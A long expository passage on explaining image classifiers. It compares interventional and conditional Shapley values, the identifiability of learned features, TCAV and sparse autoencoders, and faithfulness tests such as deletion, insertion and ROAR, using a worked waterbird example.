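All these remedies leave open what the fill is supposed to achieve. One view is that hiding a part should break its connection with the rest of the input, even if this creates unrealistic inputs. The other is that replacements should always fit the visible parts. For Shapley values, this is a choice between two definitions of u(S), the expected score when only the parts in S are known:

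- Interventional: fix the parts in S and draw the others from the data without regard to S.
- Conditional: draw the others only from cases that match the values in S.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the case for the interventional version with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, where the two inputs are always equal. A similar case arises if the worked recogniser's head is 3·h1, which ignores the water, and half of all photographs show a bird on water while the other half show neither. The average score is 1.5, and a photograph with both scores 3, so there are 1.5 points to divide:

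| Parts known | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| bird | 3 | 3 |
| water | 1.5 | 3 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

The interventional Shapley values are 1.5 for the bird and 0 for the water. The conditional values are 0.75 each, because knowing that there is water reveals that there is a bird. Conditional values therefore give credit to a part that the recogniser doesn't use.

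Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of an algorithm should treat its inputs as causes of its output. One can set any input to any value without changing the others, however they are related in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional expectations only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and attempts to "improve" it a mistake.

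The argument against this procedure concerns the inputs it creates. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten digit with some of its pixels replaced by those of other digits. The result doesn't look like a digit, and a network's output on such an image may have little to do with how it classifies real ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels "dog", which would affect the explanation of every photograph of a dog.

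Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known right answer. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features that all followed one hidden value, except that in 1% of the points the first five followed the opposite value. A detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy, so an explanation should give the five largest values to those five features. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional values failed far less often. However, outlier detection is an especially hard test for interventional values, because the detector looks for broken correlations and the interventional method itself breaks correlations.

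In their other main example, on bias, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. Janzing and colleagues could reply that zero is correct, since changing only the entry for sex no longer affects the output. But someone checking for discrimination wants to know whether the decisions still vary with sex through other entries, and the interventional value for sex cannot show this.

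Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan data and let simulated applicants set their most relevant features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the applicants followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost certain in advance. The model was linear, and for a linear model the interventional value of feature i is

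φ_i = β_i·(x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is its weight and μ_i its average. This is exactly how much the log odds change when one sets the feature to its average. The experiment is better understood as an illustration of which question these values answer.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to select only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they shared the credit within such groups. A researcher looking for genes to test would prefer this, since they need the model only to find those genes. But a less sparse model with interventional values did about as well, and fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

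*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also notes that conditional values are generally demanding to estimate. For photographs, estimating them means modelling what any hidden region could contain given the rest of the image, which brings back the problems of inpainting. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that intervenes on the inputs but uses only realistic completions.

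Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument about what a recogniser uses, because conditional values can give credit to water that the head doesn't use. But some interventions are still less informative than others. An unrealistic fill changes the input in more ways than the user intended, as the grey patches did when they lowered the score by themselves.

Chen and colleagues point out that the two versions agree when the features are independent, and suggest looking for independent factors behind the inputs. In Waterbirds, bird and background are close to being such factors, because one can paste any bird onto any background. Putting a waterbird on land removes the water and still gives the extractor a whole photograph. The beak can't be removed this way, since a bird without a beak is unrealistic whatever fills the gap, and giving it a different beak tests the effect of changing the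 beak rather than removing it.

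## Can an outside explainer give relevance to the learned features?

In the full photograph, the learned feature for the bird, h1, contributes 3 to the example recogniser's score, and the feature for the water, h2, contributes 2. We know this because we can read the features and the head's weights. An explainer that sees only photographs and scores would have to infer both, and many combinations of extractor and head produce the same scores.

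### One function, many sets of features

Suppose the head is linear, with logits Wh + b. Take any invertible matrix M, replace the features h with Mh, and replace the weights W with WM⁻¹. The logits become

WM⁻¹·Mh + b = Wh + b,

so they stay the same for every possible input. The new extractor is an ordinary network, namely the old one followed by one more linear layer.

In the worked recogniser, let g1 = h1 + h2 and g2 = h2. The head 3·g1 − g2 then computes 3·h1 + 2·h2, and all eight scores stay the same. The contributions in the full photograph do not:

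| Version | Features | Head's weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | h = (1, 1) | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| Rewritten | g = (2, 1) | 3 and −1 | 6 and −1 | 5 |

The second feature has the same value in both versions, 1 if the water is visible and 0 if not, but it contributes 2 in the original and −1 in the rewritten version. In the rewritten version the water also raises g1, and the negative weight on g2 corrects for this.

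Other mixtures split the score differently. If g1 = h1 + t·h2 and g2 = h2, the contributions are 3 + 3t and 2 − 3t, which add up to 5 for any t. At t = 2/3 they are 5 and 0, so the water feature has no weight in the head, although hiding the water still lowers the score by 2.

More queries can't distinguish these versions, because they all return the same score for every photograph. If we double h1 and halve its weight, it still contributes 3, and reordering the features changes only their names. But the contributions change when M mixes features. The Shapley values of the three regions are 1.5, 1.5 and 2 in every version, since they depend only on the scores.

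If the head has several layers, as in the textbook's division of LeNet, the features are even less constrained. The extractor could apply an invertible nonlinear function to them, and a suitable head could undo it.

### What the outputs do determine

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked when two networks with the same outputs must also have closely related features. Their proof is short. Let the networks have d features each, h and h′, and linear heads with softmax. Leaving out the biases, it runs as follows:

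1. If the probabilities agree, so do their ratios, and therefore the differences between logits: (w_k − w_1)·h = (w′_k − w′_1)·h′ for every class k.
2. Stack d of these equations into Lh = L′h′, where the rows of L and L′ are the weight differences.
3. If both matrices are invertible, h′ = L′⁻¹L·h.

The second network's features are then an invertible linear function of the first one's. This requires at least d + 1 classes for d features, because K classes give only K − 1 independent differences. A digit recogniser with 84 features and ten classes has too few classes, as does ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. A vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes has enough.

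When there are too few classes, the features may not even be linearly related. The recogniser in the worked example has two features and, counting "other", two classes. Moving the features along the direction (2, −3) doesn't affect the head's score, so an extractor could output h1 + 2q and h2 − 3q instead of h1 and h2 without changing the score, whatever q is. For example, q could record whether the photograph was taken at dusk.

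Even when there are enough classes, the theorem leaves an arbitrary invertible matrix undetermined, which is the same freedom that turned 3 and 2 into 6 and −1. It is still useful to outside explainers, because the differences between a network's log-probabilities are a linear function of its features. Someone who receives all 1,000 of the transformer's probabilities with enough precision therefore has its 768 features up to an unknown mixing.

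The theorem applies to networks whose outputs agree exactly. Roeder and colleagues also trained pairs of real networks and reported that each pair's features come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Features are statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same ones, up to some simple transformation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the factors that generated the data, such as the bird and the water. A network that learned the same meaningless mixture of these factors in every run would satisfy only the first definition.

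Their first theorem covers inner layers, from which the rest of the network computes the output nonlinearly. Suppose the outputs are identifiable and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The inner features of two runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The square root is 0 for L = 0, 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 1.73 for L = 1, so the guarantee weakens quickly. A head that ignores a direction in which the features vary doesn't meet the condition at all, because it shrinks distances in that direction to zero.

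A second theorem shows how independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining freedom in choosing the features. ICA first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them to be as statistically independent as possible. This leaves only their order and signs undetermined, and neither affects a feature's contribution. ICA could therefore supply a standard set of learned features for which different people would compute roughly the same contributions.

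Those features may not be the ones we want. ICA always returns uncorrelated features. In a collection where waterbirds usually appear on water, h1 and h2 are correlated, so ICA cannot return them. Nelson and colleagues guarantee that the true factors are recovered by assuming that these factors are independent, that the data roughly preserve distances between their values, and that the network can reconstruct its input perfectly, which training a recogniser on labels does not require.

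To measure how much freedom remains in practice, they compared two separately trained ResNet-18s and expressed the mismatch between the networks' features as a share of the feature space's diameter. Matching single units one to one left an average error of 0.38, the best linear map left 0.18, and ICA, which had no matched examples to learn from, left 0.31. In a separate test with autoencoders, ICA made each feature much more specific to one true factor on simple rendered shapes (from 0.34 to 0.79 on a scale up to 1), but only slightly more specific on photographs of a robot (from 0.42 to 0.44).

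### Why some researchers want the internals to make no difference

Many researchers consider it a virtue if such rewriting leaves the relevance values of input features unchanged. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require an explainer to give identical relevance values to any two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, a property they call implementation invariance. They reason that relevance divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and that this task doesn't involve how the network computes the output. Training might also reach either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on the random start, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which.

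Gradients have this property, since the slope of a function doesn't depend on how anyone computes the function. For the full photograph, the score's slopes with respect to beak, feet and water are 3, 3 and 2 in every version of the recogniser.

Plain gradients have a different fault. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient assigns x no relevance, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

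IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the worked recogniser example, the baseline hides all three regions, and they fade in together as α rises from 0 to 1. The unit h1 stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5, so the slope with respect to the beak is 0 for the first half of the path and 3 for the second, which averages to 1.5. The feet also get 1.5 and the water gets 2, the same as their Shapley values.

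Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can assign different relevance to the same inputs. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x1, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Both methods are implementation-invariant, so that axiom is no reason to choose one over the other.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) breaks the axiom. It starts with the score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. In the formula Kopčan uses, each share is proportional to the lower unit's value times its weight. In the example recogniser, h1 receives 3 and passes 1.5 to the beak and 1.5 to the feet.

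Suppose a second network computes the same h1 in two steps, first with a linear unit n = 1 − B for missing feet and then with h1 = max(0, A − n), which equals max(0, A + B − 1) for all inputs. In the full photograph n is 0, so it receives no relevance and none reaches the feet. The beak gets all 3. LRP therefore gives the values 1.5, 1.5 and 2 for the first network and 3, 0 and 2 for the second, although both networks produce the same output for every input.

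*Explaining Explanations* (2020) says that values that break the axiom may encode unimportant aspects of the model's structure instead of its decision surface. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same argument and counts SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds that the comparison must keep the rest of the explanation's set-up the same. For occlusion, this would include the fill. "All inputs" also includes images with grey patches, so two recognisers that agree on every ordinary photograph may still get different occlusion values without violating the axiom.

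The axiom cannot sensibly extend to learned features. The relevance of h2 has to be 2 in one version of the recogniser and −1 in the other, because the two heads use it differently. A learned feature's contribution depends on the implementation, so an explainer needs access to the implementation to determine it.

### A fuzzy-logic explainer beside the head

Klimo and Králik built an explainer for users who do have that access. It leaves the extractor and the head as they are and adds a second classifier, which receives a measure of each learned feature's importance and states its decision as a logical rule. For each image, it works as follows:

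1. Compute an importance y_i for every learned feature, for example the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to that feature.
2. Rescale the importances linearly so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
3. Give each feature the code 1 ("must be present") if its rescaled importance is above 2/3, 0 ("must be absent") if it is below 1/3, and X ("irrelevant") in between.

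The resulting string of 1s, 0s and Xs is a codeword. During training, the explainer collects the codewords of the training images. Kopčan, whose dissertation describes the same explainer in more detail, keeps a codeword only if it occurs more often in one class than in all the others combined.

To classify a new image, the explainer measures how well each stored codeword fits it. A feature whose code is 1 has a truth value equal to its rescaled importance, and a feature whose code is 0 has a truth value of 1 minus that. The explainer ignores features marked X. It then takes the lowest of the remaining truth values as the truth value of the whole codeword, because Zadeh's fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, uses the minimum for "and". The explainer chooses the class whose codeword has the highest truth value.

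Suppose five features of a digit have these importances:

| Feature | Importance | Rescaled | Code | Truth value of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.375 | X | – |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the stored codewords include 11X00 for "7" and 10X10 for "9", their truth values are 0.75 and 0.125. The second is lower because feature 4 is a very poor match for the code 1. The explainer chooses "7" and gives the rule "if features 1 and 2 are present and features 4 and 5 are absent, the digit is a 7".

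The rescaling makes such rules hard to trust. It always turns the least important feature into a 0, even if that feature supports the class. In the worked recogniser, the gradients with respect to h1 and h2 are 3 and 2, which become 1 and 0. The rule would then be "if the bird is present and the water is absent, it is a waterbird", although water raises the score. The formula also favours codewords with many Xs. A stored codeword 1XXX0 would have a truth value of 1 for this digit, higher than that of 11X00, whichever class it belonged to.

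Rewriting the features can also reverse a rule. If the new features are g1 = h1 − h2 and g2 = h2, the recogniser's head becomes 3·g1 + 5·g2. The codes change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, but every score stays the same.

### Does the importance already contain the decision?

Klimo and Králik tested the explainer on an enlarged LeNet-5, trained ten times on each of two datasets. They measured how often its class matched the network's, regardless of whether the network was right:

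| Importance measure | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feature values | 99.20% | 91.83% |
| Gradients | 99.47% | 98.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | 99.79% | 99.59% |
| DeconvNet | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| LRP | 98.35% | 93.38% |

DeconvNet is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU layer during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation does this too, but it also follows the ordinary gradient's rule of blocking the signal at every ReLU unit that was off for the image.

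Perfect agreement shows less than it seems to, because the explainer computes the importances for the class the network has already chosen. Kopčan derives them from the network's decision, and his version of LRP starts from the winning output alone. With a linear head, the gradient of the logit z_k with respect to the features is w_k, which is the same for every image. Once the network has chosen "7", the explainer receives w_7, looks up its codeword and returns "7". It would return "3" for the same image if it received w_3.

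DeconvNet probably has the same effect even in a head with several dense layers. Its rule uses the sign of the backward signal and ignores which units were on, so the result depends only on the weights and the starting class. If the classes have different codewords, this guarantees 100% agreement.

Kopčan's results on larger networks fit this account. For VGG16, the DeconvNet codewords were identical for all images in a class, across all 4,096 features. Plain gradients matched within a class for 92.53% of the codes, and raw features for 72.54%. He calls this agreement "stability" and considers it a merit, since similar images should get similar explanations. But an explanation that is the same for every image in a class can't explain why a particular image belongs to it.

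On DenseNet-121, whose head is a single linear layer, all the gradient methods gave the same values, and the fuzzy explainer using them matched the network 100% of the time. With raw features, it matched 40.24% of the time. Kopčan also fitted decision trees for comparison, and the better one reached 74.54% with the DeconvNet importances and 63.42% with raw features. He concludes that the fuzzy explainer is superior, but this holds only for importances that depend on the chosen class, since the tree did better on raw features.

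The codewords can also be very short. When Kopčan widened the irrelevant range on MNIST until only about one 1 and one 0 remained among the 84 features, plain gradients still matched the network 99.63% of the time. Two features are enough to identify one of ten classes, but they can hardly summarise how the network recognises a handwritten digit.

The raw features are better evidence because the extractor computes them before the head makes a decision. They reach 99.20% on MNIST, so a coarse pattern of high and low features is almost enough to reproduce the head's choice. This fits the tendency towards neural collapse, which makes the classes easy for many simple classifiers to separate.

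Klimo and Králik acknowledge that an explainer built to match the network cannot detect the network's mistakes. When the network misclassified an 8 as a 6, the explainer gave reasons for "6". Klimo and Králik also leave the features unexplained and say that a full explanation must cover them, since "feature 71 must be present" means little to a user.

Kopčan suggests a tool for this second task. He freezes the extractor and trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the feature vector. The user changes a feature's value with a slider and watches how the reconstructed digit and the prediction change. This may well help people form ideas about a feature, although the reconstruction also depends on what the decoder has learned.

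### From embeddings to class activation maps

The least additional access that helps is a recogniser that returns its feature vector, often called an embedding, along with the scores. If the head is linear, the explainer can then work out its weights. In the worked example, the empty photograph scores 0, the photograph without water has the features (1, 0) and scores 3, and the full photograph has (1, 1) and scores 5, so the weights are 3 for h1 and 2 for h2. For ResNet-50, this takes at least 2,049 images with logits, and their feature vectors must vary in all 2,048 dimensions. The contributions describe the features as the service returns them, so the original problem comes back if the provider mixes the entries before sending them.

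With the last feature maps as well, one can also locate the contributions in the image. Many networks, including ResNet-50, average each map F_j over its N positions to get the feature h_j. The logit is then

z_k = (1/N) · Σ_positions Σ_j w_kj·F_j(position) + b_k.

The inner sum, computed separately at each position, is the class activation map. Its average plus the bias equals the logit. Suppose the maps averaged to get h1 and h2 have four positions each. The bird's map is 4 at the upper left and 0 elsewhere, and the water's map is 2 at both lower positions and 0 at both upper ones. Both maps average 1. The class activation map is 12 at the upper left, 0 at the upper right and 4 at each lower position, which averages to the score of 5.

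A class activation map stays the same if an invertible matrix M mixes the feature maps at every position and the head undoes the mixing, because the weighted sum at each position doesn't change. Since that sum combines all the features, the map shows where the evidence for a class is but not which learned feature supplied it. Even the location is approximate, because each position in a late feature map depends on a large window of pixels.

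Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping to networks that don't end with averaging and one linear layer. It weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions, so it also needs gradients.

### Concepts defined by examples

Concept methods start from something a person can name, such as "water", and look for it in the feature vector. The best-known, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate the feature vectors of images that show the concept from those of other images. It then checks whether moving the features in the classifier's direction raises the class score, and reports how often this happens among images of the class. TCAV therefore needs access to the network's inner values and gradients.

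Defining a concept by examples can make the answer independent of M, depending on how one computes the direction. Suppose the example images with and without water are otherwise the same. On average, adding water changes h by (0, 1), so the head's output, with weights of 3 and 2, rises by 2. In the rewritten version, adding water changes g by (1, 1), and the output, with weights of 3 and −1, also rises by 3 − 1 = 2.

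TCAV instead uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If the examples cover all four combinations of bird and water, the widest-margin boundary between water and no water is h2 = 0.5 in one version and g2 = 0.5 in the other. The direction is (0, 1) in both, so the result is 2 for the original network and −1 for the rewritten one. By TCAV's measure, water would always raise the first network's score and always lower the second's, although both networks compute the same function.

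The choice of examples also matters. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) cites a finding that TCAV cannot resolve confounding. If every example of water also shows a bird, and no other image shows one, the direction for "water" becomes a mixture of both features. Even a head that computes only 3·h1 would then appear to use the water.

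### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for readable directions without asking anyone to name them first. Researchers used them mainly on language models at first and have since trained them on vision models. The autoencoder approximates each feature vector as a sum of directions d_i with strengths a_i ≥ 0, usually from a list with many more directions than the vector has entries. Training minimises

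‖h − Σ a_i·d_i‖² + λ·Σ a_i,

so it favours descriptions in which few directions are active. With a linear head, direction i contributes a_i·(w_k · d_i) to the logit, and a small remainder comes from the part of h that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. Training one takes many feature vectors, and the contributions also require the head's weights.

Sparsity selects one set of features among the many that fit, and those features may combine things we would expect to be separate. Suppose all directions have length 1. The autoencoder can describe the full photograph's h = (1, 1) using separate directions for bird and water, each with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single direction for "bird on water", (1, 1)/√2, with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The lower penalty favors including this combined direction during training if the list has room for it.

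In the explanation of the full photograph, "bird on water" would then contribute 5, whereas separate directions for bird and water would contribute 3 and 2. Both describe the same network exactly, so a readable direction is not evidence that the network itself treats the combination as a unit. A combined direction is especially useful to the autoencoder when bird and water usually occur together, which is also when a user is most likely to want them separated.

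### Testing a feature that a person has named

Reimers, Runge and Denzler use a statistical test to determine whether a property of the input, such as the size of an object or the symmetry of a skin lesion, matters to the recogniser. A person names the property. The test needs only the property's value, the recogniser's output and the true class for each image in a set, so it does not use the feature vector.

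A correlation between a property and the output doesn't show that the recogniser uses the property. Waterbirds usually appear near water, so water would correlate with the output of any good waterbird recogniser, including one that ignores water. Reimers and colleagues therefore test whether the property and the output still depend on each other among images of the same true class. They rely on Reichenbach's common cause principle, under which two quantities are dependent only if one causes the other or they share a cause. The output can't cause the property, because the recogniser computes the output afterwards. If the true class is the only possible common cause, any dependence that remains within a class means that the property affects the output.

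They first tried this on a case with a known answer, a tiny network with a single 3×2 kernel that had learned to tell noisy boxes from noisy crosses. Seven small patterns occurred in every box and in no cross, so any one of them would have been enough to separate the two classes. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the output (squared correlation of at least 0.978). Within the classes, the output still depended on only one of them, the pattern in the network's kernel.

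On MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, they tested two published recognisers:

| Property of the object | Classes where it mattered, ML-GCN | Classes where it mattered, SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Upper or lower half | 25 | 32 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

The difference between vertical and horizontal position makes sense for ML-GCN, because its training images were randomly flipped left to right. Whether an object was in the left or right half mattered only for the class "mouse". This may be chance, since 80 tests at a significance level of 0.001 produce at least one false alarm about 8% of the time. A heat map couldn't have shown whether position matters, because an object's position isn't a part of the image that one can highlight or hide.

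Negative results are harder to interpret. For a recogniser that separates two species of sparrow, the test found no effect of the size or colour of the yellow patch near the eye or the white throat, the marks birdwatchers use to tell them apart. Reimers and colleagues conclude that these marks are irrelevant to the recogniser, but they had only 120 images, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. In a skin lesion classifier, symmetry mattered for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth (p = 0.022), but showed no effect for melanoma (p = 0.632). The test could have missed a real effect for melanoma too.

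This test uses no learned features, so rewriting h into g doesn't affect it. It still can't distinguish a property from an invertible function of it, such as an object's area from the logarithm of its area. Reimers and colleagues accept this and see no reason to prefer one over the other. They suggest using heat maps to find candidate properties, since someone has to think of a property before testing it. If the maps keep highlighting the lesion, for example, one can test its shape, symmetry and colour separately. The result is a yes or no for the recogniser as a whole, so it gives no relevance value for a single decision.

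The weakest point is the assumption that the true class is the only common cause. Suppose a head computes 3·h1 and does not use the water. A waterbird standing on land shows its beak and feet and scores 3. When it swims, its feet are under water, so h1 is 0 and it scores 0. Water and score are then strongly dependent among photographs of waterbirds, so the test would wrongly count the water as relevant. Pasting the same standing bird onto land and onto water would show that the water doesn't matter, because the score would be 3 both times.

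## How are relevance values tested, and what do the tests show?

A relevance map can look convincing and still be wrong. Nobody has a full table of scores to check it against for a real photograph, so researchers test relevance values indirectly. They remove highly ranked regions and measure how the score changes, retrain the network on images without those regions, replace its weights with random numbers, or build images for which they know the correct relevance values. An explainer can do well on one test and badly on another, often because the tests assume different definitions of relevance.

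### Deletion and insertion

In the paper that introduced RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that are now widely used. Deletion hides the regions one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records the class probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in the same order, so a good ranking should give a large area. Both tests need only the recogniser's outputs and no human judgement.

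With n regions and scores s_0 to s_n along the way, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

(1/n) · Σ_t (s_(t−1) + s_t)/2.

When we hide the water, the beak and the feet in turn, the worked recogniser's score goes from 5 to 3, 0 and 0. The area is (4 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 1.83. The table compares three orders, with A for the beak, B for the feet and C for the water:

| Order | Scores in deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores in insertion | Area (higher is better) |
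|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 2, 2, 5 | 2.17 |
| A, B, C | 5, 2, 2, 0 | 2.17 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 1.83 |
| A, C, B | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 1.50 |

RISE and the Shapley values rank the water first, and occlusion ranks it last. The ranking with the water first does better on both the deletion and insertion tests, although hiding the beak alone lowers the score most. Once the beak is gone, the feet contribute nothing, so removing them second, as in the occlusion ranking, has no effect. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one region on its own, while deletion and insertion measure the effect of removing or adding regions cumulatively.

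The best deletion order is A, C, B, which is also one of the two worst insertion orders. An explainer that gives the beak and the feet the same value cannot produce this order, because the water must rank between them. The symmetry axiom requires the beak and the feet to have equal Shapley values, so Shapley values cannot achieve the best deletion result here.

The shape of a map also affects deletion and insertion results differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which applies HSIC to image regions, reports that finer grids improved its deletion results and coarser grids its insertion results. According to the paper, RISE did best on insertion and HSIC on deletion because a spread-out map reveals more of the helpful surroundings early in the insertion test. The paper favors deletion because that test starts from the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black one.

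That advantage applies only to the early part of the deletion curve, since the test ends with everything hidden. But stopping early can change the result. If we stop after hiding one region of the full photograph, the area is 1.33 when we hide the water and 1.17 when we hide the beak, so the occlusion ranking now does better.

### How the fill changes the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much such choices matter on breast MRI scans. Their vision transformer sorted scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They tested seven explainers that use the network's internals on 116 scans, hiding another 5% of the image at each step.

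They hid patches in four ways. Three filled the patches with a single value: black or white, both outside the scans' normal range, or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's computation. The table gives the deletion areas for a random ranking and four of the explainers. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and the other two combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

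| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Every explainer is clearly better than a random ranking when tested with attention masking, but only about as good as one when tested with black patches. Missingness bias is the likely reason, since black patches lower the network's confidence wherever they are, which leaves little room for a good ranking to do better than a random one. Testing with black patches alone could therefore have led someone to conclude that none of the maps was worth using.

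The order of the best two explainers is much less certain. Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, but their confidence intervals overlap in both cases. With attention masking, the two are level over the full curve. Over the first 30%, Gradient Attention Rollout has an area of 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, again with overlapping intervals. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend on the protocol. Their data support this well for how far explainers are from chance, but only weakly for which explainer is best.

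They also found that much of Grad-CAM's success comes from information about the class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should reflect what a network relies on even when the network is wrong, but the methods might rank differently on better networks.

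### Retraining after removal

When the score falls after we hide a region, either the region mattered or the network reacted to the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by retraining the network on images with the same kind of fill. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
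2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for other shares, with several networks each time.

The more informative the removed pixels were, the lower the retrained network's accuracy should be. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet photographs was right only 0.5% of the time, but a retrained one was right 63.5% of the time. Accuracy on intact photographs was 76.7%. Most of the loss without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

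Hooker and colleagues also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

On three large image collections, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking or an edge filter, which ignores the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared values across the maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original values.

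All these explainers use the network's internals. Testing a black-box explainer with ROAR would take a lot of computation, because ROAR requires a map for every training image. At 8,000 runs per map, RISE would need about 10 billion runs for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, not counting retraining.

A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different network from the one the explainer explained. Suppose the head of the recogniser in the worked example is 3·h1, which ignores the water, and 95% of the birds in the training data have a matching background. A correct map marks only the beak and the feet. If we remove these from every image and retrain, the new network can learn to use the water and still be right about 95% of the time. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect,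 and recommend removing several different shares of the pixels to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also gives better scores to blurry maps. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy. Removing half the image as a single random rectangle left it with 28%. Neither method of removal uses information about the network, but the rectangle can cover the whole bird, while scattered gaps leave its outline visible.

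They then blurred the maps of various explainers. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality from information theory, it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later version of ROAR designed to remove other distortions, such as mask shapes that reveal the class.

In the paper's example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. Some networks rely on the first pixel, while others rely on the second and do no better than chance. If an explainer always marks the pixel that the network uses, removing the marked pixel destroys the label information only for the first kind of network. If we instead change every map to mark the first pixel, removing the marked pixel always destroys the label information, so the ROAR result improves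 even though the maps no longer depend on the network.

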